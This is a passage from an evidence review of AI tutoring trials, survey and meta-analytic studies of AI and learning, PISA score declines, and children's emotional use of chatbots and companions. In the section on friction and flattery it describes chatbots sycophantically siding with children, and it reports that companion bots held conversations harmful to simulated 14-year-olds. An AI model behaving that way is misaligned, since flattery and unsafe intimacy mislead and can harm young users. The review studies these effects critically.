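The third trial, in English secondary schools, was reported in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026). It compared pupils who revised a topic with Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, with pupils who revised the same topic using anything else they liked. Both groups were meant to revise for 30 minutes a week for four weeks. On a final test of written answers, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 14.0 marks out of 35, against 11.4 for the others, an effect size of 0.33. However,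 31% of the 929 pupils who started the trial did not take that test.

The trials used such different tests and comparison groups that their effects cannot be ranked:

| Trial | What the comparison group had | Extra learning time with AI | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | No after-school sessions | Up to 18 hours | 0.24 in English |
| Tutor CoPilot | The same tutors' service without AI advice | None | 4 points on topic tests |
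| LearnLM | Human tutors on the same platform | None planned | 5.5 points, uncertain |
| Khanmigo | Usual remedial maths | None | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Sierra Leone | Ordinary maths lessons | None planned | 0.26 |
| Medly | Revision of the pupil's choice | None planned | 0.33 |

Together, the experiments support a modest version of the Brookings claim. Pupils can learn more with a well-designed AI tutor than with ordinary revision or lessons, at least over a few weeks. The Khanmigo trial casts doubt on whether schools will get the same result by adding a tutor to software and leaving pupils to use it.

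### Why Burns wants AI to work alongside teachers

Burns calls the best arrangement "hybrid vigor", a term from plant and animal breeding for offspring that outdo both parents. In her view, teachers should guide pupils' use of AI, and AI should take over some of the explaining to leave more lesson time for discussion and projects. She points out that in three of her four trials AI worked with people rather than replacing them.

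This shows that combining AI with people can work, but not that the people are necessary, because none of the three had a group of pupils who used AI unsupervised. Adults may not need human help. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for people preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. But the study counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations, which is about the size of the whole effect in Sierra Leone.

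Children seem to need an adult mainly to get them to use the tutor. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator (NSSA), a Stanford programme that studies tutoring, describes two trials of an AI reading platform with elementary pupils. When schools left pupils to work alone, 40% to 47% never used the platform, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. When people checked in with pupils and encouraged them, use increased, but not by enough, and reading scores didn't improve. NSSA concludes that schools should for now use AI to support human tutors. Susanna Loeb, one of the brief's writers, also worked on Tutor CoPilot.

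Human encouragement is therefore not enough if pupils still spend too little time learning. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours that Google had asked for, probably because the teacher made Gemini part of the lesson rather than optional. This suggests that a teacher's control of the timetable matters at least as much as her checking of the AI's messages, which is a more specific argument for teachers than Burns's.

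### Reading and writing in a second language

Brookings lists help with reading and writing, especially in a second language, among the main benefits of AI. This is plausible because a pupil who is unsure when to use "although" or "despite" can ask AI for ten examples, try a sentence of her own and make mistakes without classmates hearing. Burns makes a similar point about pupils too embarrassed to admit confusion in class.

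Of these trials, the Nigerian programme comes closest to testing this. English is the language of schooling in Nigeria, and many pupils speak another language at home. De Simone and colleagues wrote prompts with local names and customs, and pupils' scores rose on both the programme's test and the school exam. But the programme's test was multiple choice, so it did not measure whether pupils' writing improved. The researchers also did not compare pupils who spoke English at home with those who did not.

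An AI tutor that communicates in writing may help weak readers least. In both the Nigerian and the Sierra Leonean trials, pupils who started with higher scores gained more. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that some pupils struggled with reading and with the devices, and Google suspects that both problems will hold back weaker pupils. A pupil who needs help with written English has to understand the tutor's English first, unless the tutor can speak or use the pupil's own language.

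The Medly result is encouraging for one kind of writing, since pupils practised and then wrote extended answers in science. But those answers earned marks for scientific content, and a pupil can improve at that without becoming a better writer.

### Short trials and interested developers

Most of these trials lasted four to eight weeks. Novelty alone can hold pupils' attention for that long, and a test in the final week cannot show what they will remember in a year. But in Tennessee there was almost no measurable effect in the first year and a larger one in the second, when pupils practised more. The difference between the years could be chance, but it shows that a short trial may underestimate a tool's effect as well as overestimate it.

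Developers were also involved in much of this research. Medly paid for its evaluation, though an outside team ran it. Google tested its own models in Britain and Sierra Leone, and the Stanford team tested its own invention. Developers want good results and know how to get the most out of their products, so other schools may see less benefit even if the evaluation is honest.

Some of the trials had better safeguards against bias than others. In Sierra Leone, Google registered its plan of analysis in advance and hired Oxford MeasurEd to write the tests and calculate the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. In the Medly trial, AI marked the tests and class teachers checked the marks, and Harrison and colleagues recommend independent marking next time. Foundations and research councils, not Khan Academy, funded the Khanmigo researchers, who found the smallest effect on test scores.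 But their trial was also the longest, and it used a general maths test that many American schools give. Gains are usually harder to find on such a test than on one covering the exact topic pupils have just practised.

### Pupils who stop using the tool

Low use reduces the average effect. If a tutor raises the scores of pupils who use it by 0.4 standard deviations, but only a quarter of the class uses it, the class gains 0.1 on average. Results for the keen quarter alone can mislead, because those pupils would probably have improved faster anyway. Medly's original evaluation included larger estimates for pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues do not treat these as effects of Medly, and instead compare everyone assigned to each group who took the final test.

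Some pupils also miss the final test, and nobody knows how they would have scored. In the Medly trial, 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group missed it. If the missing comparison pupils were mostly strong ones who saw no point in another test, Medly would look better than it is, and if they were mostly weak, it would look worse. A smaller share was missing in Sierra Leone, where 1,637 of the 1,763 enrolled pupils took the final test, according to the AEA RCT Registry, an economists' register of trials.

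### Products that change before a trial ends

Khan Academy changed Khanmigo in January 2026, with one term of the trial left, so that it opened by default instead of requiring a click. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. The version of LearnLM that British pupils used was obsolete by the time the results appeared. A school that reads about any of these trials will be choosing a different version of the product from the one the researchers tested.

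Harrison and colleagues propose answering this with many small, fast trials, which would provide evidence sooner than large ones but not replace them. Teachers would run the trials in their own classes for a few weeks, while an online platform would assign pupils at random and analyse the scores. The first trial would give a provisional result, and later ones would show whether it recurs with other pupils, teachers and versions of the product. Researchers would then combine the trials to see how much the effect varies and why. If a tutor's effect were 0.33 in one term and 0.10 in the next, for instance, they would check whether the software had changed or teachers had stopped using it in lessons.

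The proposal depends on evidence carrying over from one version of a tool to the next. Harrison and colleagues argue that it can, because although the underlying model and interface change quickly, functions such as step-by-step feedback change more slowly, and the teaching aim behind them changes more slowly still. Google makes a related argument in *Teaching with Gemini*. It let the model change during the trial because schools would also use whatever version was current. Google presents fast trials as a complement to longer research.

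Small trials can also test one design choice at a time. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adding AI help to maths practice in the same Tennessee district. Requiring pupils to get three answers right in a row did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining that rule with AI help produced the most promising results, but they were only marginally significant. A developer could act on such a result within months and test the new version the next term.

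Eedi has followed up with a larger trial. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a planned sample of 1,200 pupils in four groups. One group has human tutors without AI, and another has an AI tutor that receives extra information about each pupil, with a person checking every message. The trial's questions, according to Eedi's announcement, *Launched*, include whether the extra information improves learning and whether any gains show up on a standardised test. The first question is close to the test of personalisation that earlier trials lacked.

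Fast trials work well for testing whether a new version teaches a topic better than the old one. They cannot detect harm that builds up slowly, such as the fall in exam scores that Strömberg and colleagues reported among Chinese pupils, which took about two years to emerge fully. Long trials can still be useful when the product changes partway through. Oreopoulos and Low recorded the date when Khanmigo began to open by default, compared messages before and after, and found no detectable change in how often pupils used it. But their trial didn't follow fixed groups of pupils for two years, because they assigned Khanmigo by grade, and many pupils moved into or out of a Khanmigo grade when the new school year began.

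## Correlational studies, meta-analyses and test scores

Few trials of AI in schools last more than a few months, so people who argue about its long-term effects on thinking often cite surveys instead. Most respondents in the two best-known surveys were adults.

### Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School found that people who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. He surveyed 666 people, the youngest aged 17, and interviewed 50. Participants reported their own AI use and how much thinking they offloaded. They rated their own critical thinking and also took performance tests, according to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025). The main test was the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which covers skills from analysing arguments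 to understanding probability.

The link was strongest among younger users. In her Brookings essay on cognitive stunting, Winthrop cites what appears to be this survey as evidence that heavy reliance on AI can harm thinking, "particularly for younger users". But the younger users in Gerlich's survey were mostly young adults, and a single survey cannot show whether anyone's thinking got worse.

Suppose 200 pupils take a reasoning test, and chatbots have no effect on reasoning. 100 of the pupils sleep badly and average 50, and 60 of them use a chatbot every day because they are too tired to do their homework. The other 100 sleep well and average 70, and only 20 of them use a chatbot every day. The 80 daily users then average 55, and the other 120 pupils average about 63. A survey would find this gap of about eight points even though AI caused none of it. This is called confounding, where a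 third factor (here, sleep) affects both AI use and scores.

Reverse causation could also explain the same gap, if pupils who reason poorly give more of their homework to a chatbot. A researcher who had recorded sleep could adjust for it, but would still need to know whether the weak reasoning or the chatbot use came first.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work about 936 tasks they had done with it. Participants said whether they had thought critically about each task and whether AI had changed the effort this took. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. *America's math and reading scores tanked after schools ditched textbooks for screens* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that a Microsoft study from the same month linked AI use to worse "critical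 thinking skills". If that study is this survey, the claim goes too far, because the researchers didn't test anyone's skills, and people can think less about a routine task, such as wording an email, without becoming worse at critical thinking.

### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

PISA 2025 provides much better survey evidence about children, since more than 760,000 15-year-olds took its tests and many answered questions about AI. Those who never or almost never used AI to draft writing assignments averaged 509 in science, compared with 481 for those who did so almost every day, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). This 28-point gap is an effect size of roughly 0.28. The OECD estimates that students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of school.

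Family background does not explain the 28-point gap, which is already adjusted for it. The OECD found that frequent users tend to come from better-off families, whose children usually score higher, so the gap would probably be smaller without the adjustment.

Other differences between students could explain much of the correlation between AI use and test scores. For summarising texts and researching new topics, the OECD found that students who used AI between once a month and twice a week did better than those who used it twice a year or less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each use did a little harm. Students who used AI "to help me learn" every week scored about the same as those who never used it for that purpose. Almost-daily users also reported more curiosity, so AI use varies with students' attitudes as well as their income.

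The test was in science, and students who have AI draft their essays lose practice in writing, which should affect their science scores only indirectly. A gap this large therefore suggests that these students either use AI for much of their other homework too or were weaker students to begin with.

PISA provides little support for one popular remedy, lessons in judging what AI produces. Among daily AI users, those who regularly had such lessons scored 13 points higher in science, according to The Star. But across all students, the OECD found no link between these lessons and science scores after adjusting for students' and schools' backgrounds.

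### Following the same pupils over time

The study of Chinese pupils by Strömberg and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it compares pupils' scores before and after they started using AI. Before the users started, their average exam scores differed by only about 0.2% from those of pupils who never used AI, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel, so the users were not already falling behind.

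Something else could still have lowered pupils' marks just as they started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another part of China. She might turn to AI because nobody at home can help with homework, and her marks might fall because her parents are away. Strömberg and colleagues reply that among pupils who were not using AI, only five had their marks fall over six months by more than 20%, the average loss among users. The World Bank accepts that such events probably explain very little of the result.

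The loss in monthly exams was 1.4 standard deviations, seven times the loss in the Turkish trial. Part of the difference arises because Strömberg and colleagues averaged each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects, which evens out good and bad results and so narrows the spread between pupils. Measured against the spread of marks in a single subject, the loss was about 0.7 standard deviations. Five months of AI use lowered scores by about 25% in early 2023 but by about 16% in June 2025, which may mean that pupils or teachers were adapting.

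This is the strongest non-experimental evidence that unsupervised AI use harms schoolchildren. But it comes from one county and relies on pupils remembering when they first used AI. An effect this large needs confirmation elsewhere.

### Meta-analyses that find large gains

While these studies suggest harm, many meta-analyses report that AI greatly improves learning. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight:

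pooled effect = (weight₁ × effect₁ + weight₂ × effect₂ + …) ÷ (weight₁ + weight₂ + …)

If a study of 40 students finds an effect of 0.9 and a study of 960 finds 0.1, the simple average is 0.5. Weighting each study by its number of students gives 0.13.

The most prominent of these papers was by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University. They combined 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported an effect size of 0.867 on learning performance, more than twice what intensive human tutoring typically achieves in a year. The journal retracted the paper in April 2026, almost a year after publishing it, and by then other researchers had cited it hundreds of times.

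Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic had found that Wang and Fan weighted studies wrongly and included one that a journal had already retracted. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they also noticed that Wang and Fan's chart of results implied an effect closer to 0.5.

Other meta-analyses have reported similar or larger gains. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* reports an effect size of 0.683 from 19 studies. Yeo and Lansford (2025), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Educational Functioning*, included many types of AI and found a correlation of 0.53 with better cognition. This converts to an effect size of about 1.25, which would move an average student above roughly 89% of the comparison group. None of the larger school trials of AI tutors has found an effect close to that size.

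One reason for such high averages is publication bias, since researchers are more likely to publish a study that found a gain. Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses. After they corrected for this bias, the average fell by about two-thirds, to 0.196, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.32.

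Weak comparison groups are another reason. If one class gets ChatGPT, new exercises and weekly feedback while another has its usual lectures, the exercises or the feedback may explain why the first class does better. Alyssa Lawson and colleagues checked the studies behind two meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's, and found that most did not give the two groups comparable teaching, according to the National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*.

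The choice of test can also inflate the result if students can still use ChatGPT in the final test or if researchers grade an essay written with it. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on these meta-analyses, treats the choice of outcome measures as a central weakness of the field. Many of the studies are also too short to show whether a gain lasts.

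*LLAMA LIMA*, by Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), is a more careful meta-analysis, limited to generative AI in mathematics. The team searches for new studies every two months, publishes an updated result each time, and removes studies that turn out to be unsuitable. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants and gives an effect of 0.52, with a plausible range from 0.32 to 0.72, down from 0.57 in the previous version.

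| Meta-analysis | What it combined | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Fan (retracted) | 51 studies of ChatGPT | 0.87 |
| *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* | 19 studies of generative AI | 0.68 |
| Strohmaier and colleagues | 37 studies of generative AI in maths | 0.52 |
| Bartoš and colleagues | 1,840 results for AI of all kinds | 0.20 after correction for publication bias |

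Strohmaier and colleagues found no evidence of publication bias, but such bias is hard to detect when there are only 37 studies and they differ a lot. The studies are also small, averaging about 164 participants. The much larger Khanmigo trial found a gain of less than 0.1 a year. An effect of 0.52 is therefore probably more than most schools should expect.

### How the same research can show gains and harm

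In the Chinese study, six months with AI raised pupils' homework scores by 1.9 standard deviations and lowered their exam scores by 1.4. A meta-analysis would count this as one of the largest gains or one of the largest losses on record, depending on which scores it used.

How students use AI also matters. Most studies in these meta-analyses test lessons designed by a researcher or teacher, whereas the Chinese pupils chose their own tools and used them at home. Strohmaier and colleagues found larger gains where AI supplemented a teacher's instruction, and where pupils worked in groups, with a teacher or in tutoring sessions rather than alone. This fits the Brookings distinction between narrow and wide use. However, this comparison is itself correlational, as studies with more teacher involvement may also have had better lessons or more enthusiastic schools.

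Winthrop relies on a similar distinction when she argues, just after describing the evidence of harm, that narrow use of AI can help children think. She cites a review of 84 empirical studies, which found that AI can be integrated to support learning. This is compatible with the evidence of harm, but it shows only that good results are possible. Winthrop gives no average effect or count of the studies that found harm.

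Results vary so much that a headteacher can predict almost nothing about AI's effect in her school from an average learning gain of 0.2. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.9, and they could not identify any type of use that consistently helped.

### Mobile internet as a precedent

Brookings also cites Jain and Stemper's *3G internet and human capital development*, a study of 82 countries, as a warning about new technology. Jain and Stemper combined maps of 3G mobile internet coverage between 2000 and 2018 with students' PISA scores. They estimated the learning loss associated with 3G coverage at about five PISA points, or roughly a quarter of a year of learning.

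Jain and Stemper compared changes in scores, as in the Chinese study, using the fact that 3G coverage reached villages, towns and cities within a country at different times. Simply comparing students with and without 3G could have been misleading, because places with good coverage also tend to be richer. Comparing changes removes the effect of any fixed difference between towns and villages, and of anything that affected the whole country equally. The results would still be misleading if town schools had been getting worse for another reason.

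Test score losses were largest among girls, students whose parents had less education, and students in poorer countries, according to the University of Auckland's *Study reveals impact of internet use on student test scores* (2024). The same groups had the largest increases in time online, which makes it more likely that internet use was the cause.

But *Impact of 3G Mobile Internet on Education in Brazil* compares test scores before and after 3G reached each municipality and finds no change in grades 5 or 9. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect of even 0.01 standard deviations after two years, whereas Jain and Stemper found a loss of about 0.05. The precedent is therefore less secure than Brookings suggests.

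Even if 3G did lower scores, it probably did so differently from how AI might. It gave teenagers social media, games and videos on personal devices that their parents could not easily supervise. These compete with schoolwork for time and attention, while a chatbot can do the schoolwork itself. That could make AI more harmful than 3G, but a chatbot can also explain a maths problem. The 3G study supports the view that access to technology does not guarantee learning, but it is not a basis for predicting the effect of AI.

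Researchers will also find it hard to use this method to study AI. Phone companies built 3G masts one area at a time, but ChatGPT reached most of the world at once, on devices people already had. Without a gradual rollout, researchers have to compare people who chose to start using AI at different times, as Stromberg and colleagues did.

### Falling test scores

The newest international scores, from PISA 2025, show the lowest OECD averages on record in reading, maths and science. The table shows the changes in points. The figures for 2015 to 2022 are approximate because they come from subtracting the 2022 to 2025 change from the 2015 to 2025 change.

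| Subject | 2015 to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 | 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −14 | −14 | −28 |
| Maths | −13 | −9 | −22 |
| Science | −7 | 0 | −7 |

About half of the ten-year fall in reading scores and more than half of the fall in maths scores happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that part of the decline. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* dates the peak in reading to around 2012 and the sharpest fall in maths to the years after 2018. The causes of the earlier declines may also have continued to lower scores after 2022.

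AI could still have added to the decline. Reading scores fell as much in the three years after 2022 as in the seven years before. Better-off students, who use AI more often, lost 20 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged students lost 4. Students also reported spending 11% less time on homework than in 2022. All of this would be expected if some students were using AI to do their homework.

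One might also expect this for other reasons. The students who took PISA in 2025 were about 10 when the pandemic closed their schools. The OECD links weaker reading to longer screen time and less reading for pleasure, which both began before ChatGPT. It also found that "hasty reading", in which students read fast but inaccurately, nearly doubled to 9% between 2018 and 2025. Part of that increase may predate chatbots too.

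American results raise the same problem. Fifteen-year-olds' reading scores also fell by 14 points between 2022 and 2025, according to The Pulse of NH's *US students’ reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (2026). Fourth and eighth graders' reading scores fell in the 2024 national tests. Most fourth graders are nine or ten, too young to have a ChatGPT account under OpenAI's rules, so AI is an unlikely explanation for their results.

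The science scores suggest that any harm across whole countries has so far been smaller than in the Chinese study. If the fifth of students who use AI almost daily had each lost 0.7 standard deviations, or about 70 PISA points, the average would have fallen by 14 points. Reading scores did fall by 14 points, but they were already declining, and science scores did not fall. Something else may have offset a loss in science, but it would have had to do so across the OECD as a whole.

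Comparing countries by their current AI use doesn't show whether AI lowers scores either. Students in Singapore and South Korea use AI for schoolwork more than those in Japan and Estonia, and all four countries score far above average in science. A better test would compare AI use with changes in scores. Hardly any students used chatbots before the 2022 tests, so a country's level of use in 2025 is also its increase since then. If AI were lowering scores substantially, they should have fallen most where students took it up fastest, although researchers would still have to rule out other changes in those countries, such as longer school closures.

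## Interviews, surveys and trials: AI and children's social and emotional development

The Brookings report puts social and emotional development second on its list of risks. Newsday quotes its warning that AI can undermine children's ability to "form relationships, recover from setbacks and maintain mental health". The warning covers general-purpose chatbots as well as AI companions, because children turn to both for friendship.

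### Friction and flattery

In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public, Winthrop gave the example of a child who tells a chatbot that she hates her parents for wanting her to wash the dishes. Winthrop said the chatbot would probably tell the child that she is right and misunderstood, while a friend would be more likely to answer, "Dude, I wash the dishes all the time in my house."

The friend's answer is less pleasant but more useful, because the child learns that other children have chores too. She has to defend her complaint or drop it, and if they quarrel, they have to make up afterwards. Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, quotes a member of the Delphi panel who told Brookings that people learn empathy "when we misunderstand and recover". A chatbot that always takes the child's side gives her no practice in recovering from a misunderstanding.

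According to Piedmont Exedra, Winthrop believes that young people who spend a lot of time with AI companions are "de-skilling" in basic human interaction. She also told Education Week (2026) that children who get used to constant praise may become unable to take feedback. That would affect their schoolwork as well as their friendships, since a pupil who can't bear criticism of her argument will struggle to improve it.

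Chatbots flatter people partly because of how developers train them. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, explain that developers ask people to choose the answers they find more helpful or satisfying, then adjust the model to produce more answers like those. If most people choose the sympathetic reply to the complaint about the dishes, the model will become more sympathetic, whether or not that is good for the child. Winthrop describes chatbots as designed to agree with children, whereas Nagata and colleagues call sycophancy a by-product of training. Either way, a company could train a chatbot to disagree more often, but children might then use it less.

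Nagata and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that hundreds of such conversations would make a child worse at friendship. That probably depends on how much of her social life they replace. A girl who complains to a chatbot for ten minutes and then has lunch with six friends will still meet plenty of disagreement. Children have also long confided in diaries and doting grandparents without being challenged.

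### Artificial intimacy

The Brookings report uses the term "artificial intimacy" for the closeness a child can feel with a chatbot that simulates affection. It attributes this closeness partly to "banal deception", meaning small humanlike touches such as a chatbot calling itself "I". Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) adds that chatbots ask users to wait while they "think" and express sympathy when someone is struggling. In *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker describe a range of such features, from a breezy "Sure thing!" or three dots that suggest typing to emotional support and sexual role-play.

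A child can know that a chatbot is a machine and still respond to these cues. Nagata and colleagues report that people who see a chatbot as more human and empathetic tend to be more attached to it and to have more trouble controlling their use of it. But the attachment could come first, since someone who confides in a chatbot every night may start to think of it as a person.

Human-like design also makes it hard to separate AI companions from other chatbots. In May 2026 the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada told its 50,000 members that AI that simulates friendship or counselling should stay out of schools. Phil McRae, an officer of the association who also served on the Brookings steering group, acknowledged that the association still has to work out whether this covers a general-purpose chatbot that a pupil can ask to act as a friend.

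Roytburg writes that some teenagers spend nearly 100 minutes a day with personalised chatbots. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* gives a similar figure of 93 minutes a day, the 2024 average for users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That average covers users of all ages on only one app, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical teenager spends talking to AI.

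The most serious evidence comes from a few cases. The report mentions a lawsuit against Character.AI that followed the suicide of a teenage boy who had intense emotional conversations with one of its characters. Researchers from Stanford and Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families on media, used test accounts to pose as 14-year-olds. With little prompting, AI companions from Character.AI, Nomi and Replika held conversations that could harm a young person's mental health. The tests show that the products' safeguards were inadequate, but not how many real children have such conversations or what happens to them afterwards. Common Sense Media advises against AI companions for anyone under 18, and Character.AI has since removed open-ended chat for that age group, according to Axios' *AI companions* (2026).

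### What teachers and students told Brookings

In the Brookings interviews, nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's influence on students' well-being, while only 7% of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. These percentages may not count people, but if they do, the 7% is only about five students.

Burns and colleagues give two possible explanations for the gap. Students may not be emotionally dependent on AI, or they may lack "the self-reflective capacity" to recognise that they are. The second is plausible, because people of any age can be slow to notice a dependence. But it is hard to test with interviews, because a student who reports a problem would confirm the teachers' fears, while one who reports none could be unaware of having one.

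Other explanations are possible. A 15-year-old may not want to tell an adult researcher about an AI girlfriend. Teachers were also describing a worry about students in general, whereas students may have thought mainly about their own lives. A teacher with 120 students could reasonably worry after seeing two of them withdraw from their friends, even if the other 118 were fine.

The testimony alone doesn't show whether the teachers or the students are right, and it is weak evidence that emotional harm is already widespread. Researchers could learn more by measuring students' friendships and loneliness directly, or by asking their friends and parents what has changed.

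### How many teenagers use AI for company

Common Sense Media reported in July 2025 that 72% of the American teenagers it surveyed had used an AI companion at least once. More than half used one at least a few times a month, according to K-12 Dive, and 13% used one daily, according to School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health*.

In the survey, 46% of respondents saw the AI products as tools or programs. A third used them for social interaction and relationships, a category that also included role-play and conversation practice, and only 12% used them for emotional or mental health support. The survey therefore doesn't show that 72% of teenagers have an AI friend. In its slides, Brookings highlights that one in three American teenagers like talking to an AI friend at least as much as to a human. That figure includes both teenagers who prefer AI and those who like both equally.

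Pew's figure for teenagers who had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot was also 12%. Nagata and colleagues cite a newer estimate of nearly one in five. The questions differed, so the higher figure may not reflect an increase, but all three figures suggest that a substantial minority of teenagers use AI in this way.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, published much higher figures in *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). CDT surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents online from June to August 2025, using quotas and weighting to make each sample resemble the national population. Among the students, 42% said that they or a friend had used AI as a friend or companion in the past school year, and 19% said that they or a friend had used it to have a romantic relationship.

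Most news stories said these figures covered the student or "someone they know", as in Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025). With either wording, one student's relationship can lead several others to answer yes, so the share of students who have had such a relationship themselves could be far below 19%.

Suppose each student answers for herself and five friends, knows what all of them do, and each of the six has the same independent chance *p* of having had an AI romance. The chance that none of them has is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself six times, so:

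share answering yes = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶

If 19% answer yes, (1 − *p*)⁶ is 0.81. The sixth root of 0.81 is about 0.965, so *p* is about 3.5%. The result depends heavily on how many friends students have in mind:

| Friends each student has in mind | Individual rate if 19% answer yes (romance) | Individual rate if 42% answer yes (companionship) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 42% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 16.6% |
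| 5 | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 4.8% |

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because friends tend to have similar habits. If AI romances cluster in certain groups of friends, fewer students will know of one, so the individual rate behind the 19% must be higher than the table suggests. It must also be higher if students hide these relationships from their friends. But rumours and jokes would make the 19% too high.

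The other surveys provide a rough check. In CDT's survey, 42% of students also said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support. Pew and Common Sense Media each found that about 12% of teenagers had personally used it for a similar purpose. These figures are consistent if each CDT answer covers the student and about three friends. On that assumption, about 5% of students would have had a romantic relationship with AI, or roughly 50 in a high school of 1,000. School counsellors should know about this minority, but it is much smaller than the headlines implied.

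Laird and colleagues also found that 32% of students who said their school used AI for many purposes reported that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 9% of those who reported few or no uses. Schools could be contributing to this by making AI familiar. Among students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% did so on a device, tool or program that their school provided. But students who are keen on AI may notice more of its uses in class and have friends who share their interest, so the link doesn't show that using AI in school leads to romantic relationships with it.

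### Whether chatbots make people lonelier

Brookings cites decades of research showing that children need warm relationships to learn, including studies of Romanian orphans who suffered lasting developmental delays after extreme neglect. But a teenager who talks to a chatbot after school is in a very different situation from a neglected orphan. The harm Brookings fears depends on chatbots replacing human contact or making it worse.

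*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot.

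In the trial's best-known result, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked. Someone having a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more for that reason. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Brookings acknowledges in its commentary that the direction of cause is unclear.

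The companion paper to this trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists separate scales for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Separate scales are useful because someone can depend on a chatbot without being lonely. Citing the same two studies, Brookings adds that few ChatGPT users form emotional connections with it, but those who do are often among its heaviest users.

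Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared adults who chatted daily with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, to adults who had no chatbot and played word games instead. After 21 days, it found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or relationships among the 183 participants, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

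This is evidence that a few weeks with a companion does not make the average adult lonelier. But a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect, and people who agree to use Replika for research may differ from those who seek it out because they are unhappy. Participants who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with other people more. The people most likely to become attached could therefore be affected even if the average effect is zero.

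In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed Character.AI users for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later. Among the 331 who had kept using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This suggests that some people who start using a chatbot for another purpose later come to treat it as a friend.

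Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and that those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The two links had standardised strengths of −0.17 and about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the estimated effect of chatbot use through lost human contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation above average would thus have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route, enough to move them from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. The estimate also depends on chatbot use being the cause, but Zhang and colleagues measured use, human contact and well-being together in the second survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends first and then turned to a chatbot. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s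 before the study ended, so the results are a poor guide to sustained use by children.

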